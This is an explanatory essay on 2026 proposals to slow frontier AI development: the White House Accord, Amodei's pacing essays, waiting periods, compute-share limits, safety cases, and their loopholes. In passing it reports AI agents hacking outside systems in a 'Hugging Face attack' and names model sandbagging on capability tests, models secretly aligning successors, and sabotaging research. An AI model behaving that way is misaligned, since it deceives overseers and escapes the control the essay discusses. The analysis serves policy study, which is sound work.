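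The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow it. Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face attack, also said companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

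Amodei went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Under his three-step plan, each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

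Altman and Musk also called for a slowdown that month. ABC News listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, profit, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

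1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

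The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but for now it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. A company that ignored the accord would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill, but the accord sets no fines.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls work, not whether it should build the model. Deutscher (2026) also notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of these practices, and that existing safeguards had not always worked.

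The accord could still help. In July, OpenAI had not switched on its reasoning monitors for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a team responsible for checking such controls might have noticed. But its warnings would matter only if managers acted on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility.

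### The November offers

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a US law. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent AI models from building their successors without human involvement, and the government would have a way to pace frontier AI development. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

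Under the speed limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic itself has promised to wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. It also delayed a large training run by six weeks, though its other research continued.

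On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

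Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore leave much of the recent progress in AI agents unrestricted. The offer to collaborate has some value, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet agreed on what to measure or where to set the limits.

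### How each method works, and how to get around it

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the employees' statement, compares several ways to slow companies down. It suggests that the government start with the simplest, such as ordering companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers, which would amount to a pause on frontier development. The project thinks this would need almost no preparation. It treats the pause as a stopgap because companies could generate training data beforehand and use it as soon as the pause ended, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

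Waiting periods are less drastic. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing models to help with AI research only once they are about nine months old. This would delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or secretly align its successor to itself. The public would probably get to use each model before it sped up research inside the company, which would give people outside a better idea of what was coming. The rule has the most effect if AI is speeding up research a lot, so people who doubt that it will can support the rule because they would expect it to slow research very little.

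A company could get around a waiting period by splitting one big improvement into many small ones and arguing that no single model was significantly more capable. It could also describe capability research as safety testing. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this, but warns that exceptions for safety work might make cheating easier.

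Limits on *compute shares* restrict how much research companies can do, whichever models they use to help. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The company might cheat by paying a customer to generate training data and then buying the data, so the rules would have to ban buying such data and training on customers' records.

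Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because many projects are both. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay for all of it but share the benefits with its rivals. However, a company might keep its best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a 5 percent minimum for safety and raising it once the publication rules work.

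Gan's equations for the takeoff period give a rough estimate of how much the compute limit would lengthen it. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would produce as many capability gains as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research. On that assumption, if the limit cut capability research from half of a company's compute to 5 percent, the takeoff would last about 28 months instead of 18. If safety research produced no capability gains, the takeoff would last 33 months.

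However, most of the ten extra months come too early. Because compute keeps growing, the second half of the climb takes less than four months, compared with just under three at full speed. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that any fixed percentage has this weakness. Time near the end is more valuable because mistakes are more dangerous then and better models can help with safety research. A limit that tightened as models improved would put more of the delay near the end.

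*Capability limits* try to do this directly by stopping a company when its model reaches a certain test score, until the company meets some condition. A company could cheat by making its model do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and have AI models search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Even without cheating, the score has to measure the dangerous ability, and Kaplan's objections to perplexity show how hard it is to choose a measure that does.

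### Safety cases and the evaluators inside

Requiring a safety case for each new model would slow a company only when its systems are dangerous. If staff catch a model trying to align its successor to itself, for example, the useful response is to withdraw that model, which a general speed limit doesn't require. Safety cases would also give companies a reason to use safer designs, even if they cost more. In August the AI Futures Project called this requirement probably the best system in the long run, but said it would need more preparation than the other methods.

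Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project argues against relying on safety-case-based pacing now. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes might be worse than expected (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, 2026). Judging models one at a time also doesn't account for the risk that a foreign government will steal the method for building a dangerous model that a company has decided not to deploy.

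Westover's other main objection is that until somebody knows how to write a convincing safety case, auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve each model. He expects that dangerous development would continue, but with official approval. He also worries that auditors could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and that companies would avoid running realistic tests in which their models might misbehave.

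These are strong reasons not to rely on safety cases alone to slow development, but weaker reasons to leave them out, since a government could limit compute and also refuse to let an obviously dangerous model run. Westover himself wants people to develop the science of risk assessment and use its results to decide how fast AI development should go. Until that science is developed, he would bar models less than six months old from AI research, or cap the compute companies use for that research, while companies secure themselves against foreign intelligence services.

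A safety-case system would also need a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project suggests that outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and gives an average of about 1 percent a month as an example limit, which it admits is enormous. The US aviation regulator accepts at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a crash is far less serious than humanity permanently losing control.

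If a monthly risk limit makes companies slow down, it also allows more total risk, because the danger lasts for more months. Three companies that each create a 1 percent risk per month create a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, close to the 40 percent the AI Futures Project was aiming for. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, the same limit would allow a total of nearly 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the regulator would have to lower the monthly limit to about 0.6 percent.

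All of these methods need someone who can see what a company is doing. Embedded evaluators could check how much compute goes to research, which models do the work, and whether the company is keeping its promises, though the evaluators don't slow development themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators on these terms.

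A company could still limit what evaluators see or what they may tell others. For example, readers of METR's October assessment could not judge whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. Evaluators would be more useful if they could report a broken promise to a regulator without the company's permission. The AI Futures Project also suggests having AI models do some of the auditing, because their operators can later erase the models' memory of what they saw.

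### How much time would the November measures buy?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects of the November proposals in Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His figures are medians from very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
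| 14 day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay has even less effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic delayed one run while the rest of its research continued, so when the run began, it could use much of what it had learned in those six weeks.

The estimates for the waiting periods are generous. For the longer period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. For the shorter one, he assumes companies follow it throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment, which no other company has to join. If a rival is close behind and doesn't wait, the world gets less extra time than the table shows.

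Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, gets a larger number, 84 days, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. He means this as an optimistic estimate, and still finds the offer hopelessly small.

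Häggström's twelve weeks and Lifland's four differ mainly because research continues during a wait. Suppose, for illustration, that the newest model makes research three times as fast as people working alone, and the one before it makes research twice as fast. While the newest model waits, the company works at two thirds of the speed that model would allow, so it loses a little under five days in each 14-day wait. Over six generations, that adds up to four weeks rather than twelve.

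Even the longer wait is short compared with the time the remaining work will take. If a dangerous system would arrive six months before researchers had a good enough safety case for it, a two-month delay would close a third of the gap. Lifland thinks it will take more than a year or two to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, Amodei's proposals would help but leave most of the problem unsolved.

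### What would the time do to the risk?

Estimates of the effect on risk are much less certain than estimates of delay. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a safety-case system lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. But the project says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how difficult alignment is.

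Safety research needs compute as well as time. In Gan's results from October 2026, the chance falls from the project's 75 percent to 51 percent if companies use compute that would otherwise serve customers for additional safety research. This roughly halves the total danger in his hazard formula, from 1.39 to 0.71. A common speed limit that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year helps slightly more, lowering the chance to 47 percent.

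Gan assumes that more compute reliably produces more safety knowledge, and that this knowledge makes all later models safer. If safety research instead needs a new idea or a few years of real-world experience, extra compute will help less. Companies would also lose revenue, and those in a race would use some of the added safety to go faster, so a minimum share of compute for safety research works better with a limit on capability research.

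### Would progress jump when the slowdown ended?

One objection is that slowing down only postpones progress. Unused compute or ideas can build up into a *capability overhang*, which lets progress jump when the slowdown ends. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder".

Suppose every company stopped capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, while the world's supply of compute kept doubling every six months. There would be four times as much compute when research resumed. In Gan's model, research would then go twice as fast, so the takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18. A year's pause would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months, and people would have less time to react during the most dangerous part.

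The pause would still be useful despite this objection, because it would leave a year for safety research before the climb began. But the objection shows that governments would have to plan how to end a slowdown. Companies can make money by using the spare chips to serve customers, but they can switch them back to research in a day. Limiting the growth of compute during the pause would preserve more of the delay, and a limit on research compute could stay in place when the pause ended. The AI Futures Project worries about overhang mostly in long international agreements, where far more compute could build up.

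### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would use export controls to protect the American lead, and supports three bills on chips. The AI Futures Project also wants to stay ahead of China, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because it would have less to copy. On that estimate, American companies could delay by two to five months and still be ahead.

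Slowing down could also help with security. If China could steal the best American model on the day it was finished, racing ahead would gain the United States almost nothing. A company that slowed down to secure its model weights could have a smaller lead today but a larger one when models became truly dangerous.

This reasoning supports a slowdown of months, perhaps up to a year. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, but he says little about it in his second essay and claims there that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He and Lifland agree on most of the next steps but disagree about how much those steps would reduce the risk.

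### The people who would die waiting

Delay also harms people, since powerful AI might save many of the roughly 60 million who die each year. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people alive today, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. But under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, because safety work is most useful at that point.

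Even this argument leaves room for some delay. Suppose superintelligence would immediately end all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. At most 60 million people, or about 0.7 percent of the world's population, would die during a year's delay. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.7 percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's example, a delay of roughly a year lowers that chance by 35 points, about fifty times the reduction needed. Even if those numbers were far too optimistic, the delay would still save lives on average.

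By the same calculation, once another year of safety research lowers the risk by less than 0.7 points, waiting longer leads to more deaths than it prevents. People who also value future generations would wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Companies can still use existing models for medical research during a slowdown, so pausing work on more capable models wouldn't stop all progress towards cures.

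### Wasted time

A slowdown is not much use if nobody does the work it is meant to allow, and it does not by itself make companies do more safety research. Companies could spend the months improving products instead, and governments could treat the lower pace as a reason to put off laws. Amodei acknowledges this problem when he says the stakes are too high for pacing to be an "empty exercise".

Rules could require companies to use a slowdown for safety work. They could set a minimum share of compute for safety research, or make the end of the slowdown depend on results instead of a date. For example, a company might resume only after outside testers had tried and failed to steal its model weights. Companies might then press for an easy test, so somebody else should design it.

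Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that strict pacing would be good once the Automated Coder arrives, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether it would be good already. Starting early uses up some of the lead over China while models are less dangerous. But governments that wait may not recognise the milestone until companies have passed it. All the project's members support moderate trials now, such as a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent, so that regulators can find the loopholes before they matter.

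### Is it legal to agree to go slower?

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by rival companies to delay better products can look like a cartel. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal in which frontier developers would stop if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, treats this as one of the main obstacles. It describes four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among the developers, a shared auditor whose findings bind them all, and a legal duty to stop.

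Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust action may discourage joint testing and information sharing even when they would clearly benefit the public. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of this problem. It quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same, a condition that competitors would want to discuss with each other.

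The concern became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treated the companies' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. To win, they would have to prove that the companies had actually agreed, and similar public statements are weak evidence of that. The suit could still make executives more careful about what they discuss, including at the regular meetings the White House Accord calls for.

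Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, since companies could use a broad exemption to divide up customers or keep prices high. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree on the period among themselves. Each company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic has offered to do for 14 days.

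### Should one company stop?

Häggström compared the proposal in Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He wants the company to stop the car. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do, so Anthropic has no excuse for making the longer wait depend on a law that also binds OpenAI.

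Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait as practice and supports most of Amodei's proposed law, but he wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China that it was serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but move only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

Others think a company that stops alone would achieve little. The writer Scott Alexander argued this in November in *Against SURA* (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), and Häggström, Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin disagreed with him. Gan's model partly supports both sides, because in it a company that nearly stops its capability research lowers the risk substantially, but a catastrophe remains more likely than not.

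The model leaves out how governments and rivals would respond if a company gave up billions of dollars because it thought its own product was too dangerous, and that response might matter most. They might finally believe the warnings, or they might hire the company's researchers and carry on. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He hasn't said what evidence would convince him, so an embedded evaluator could not check whether Anthropic was keeping that promise.
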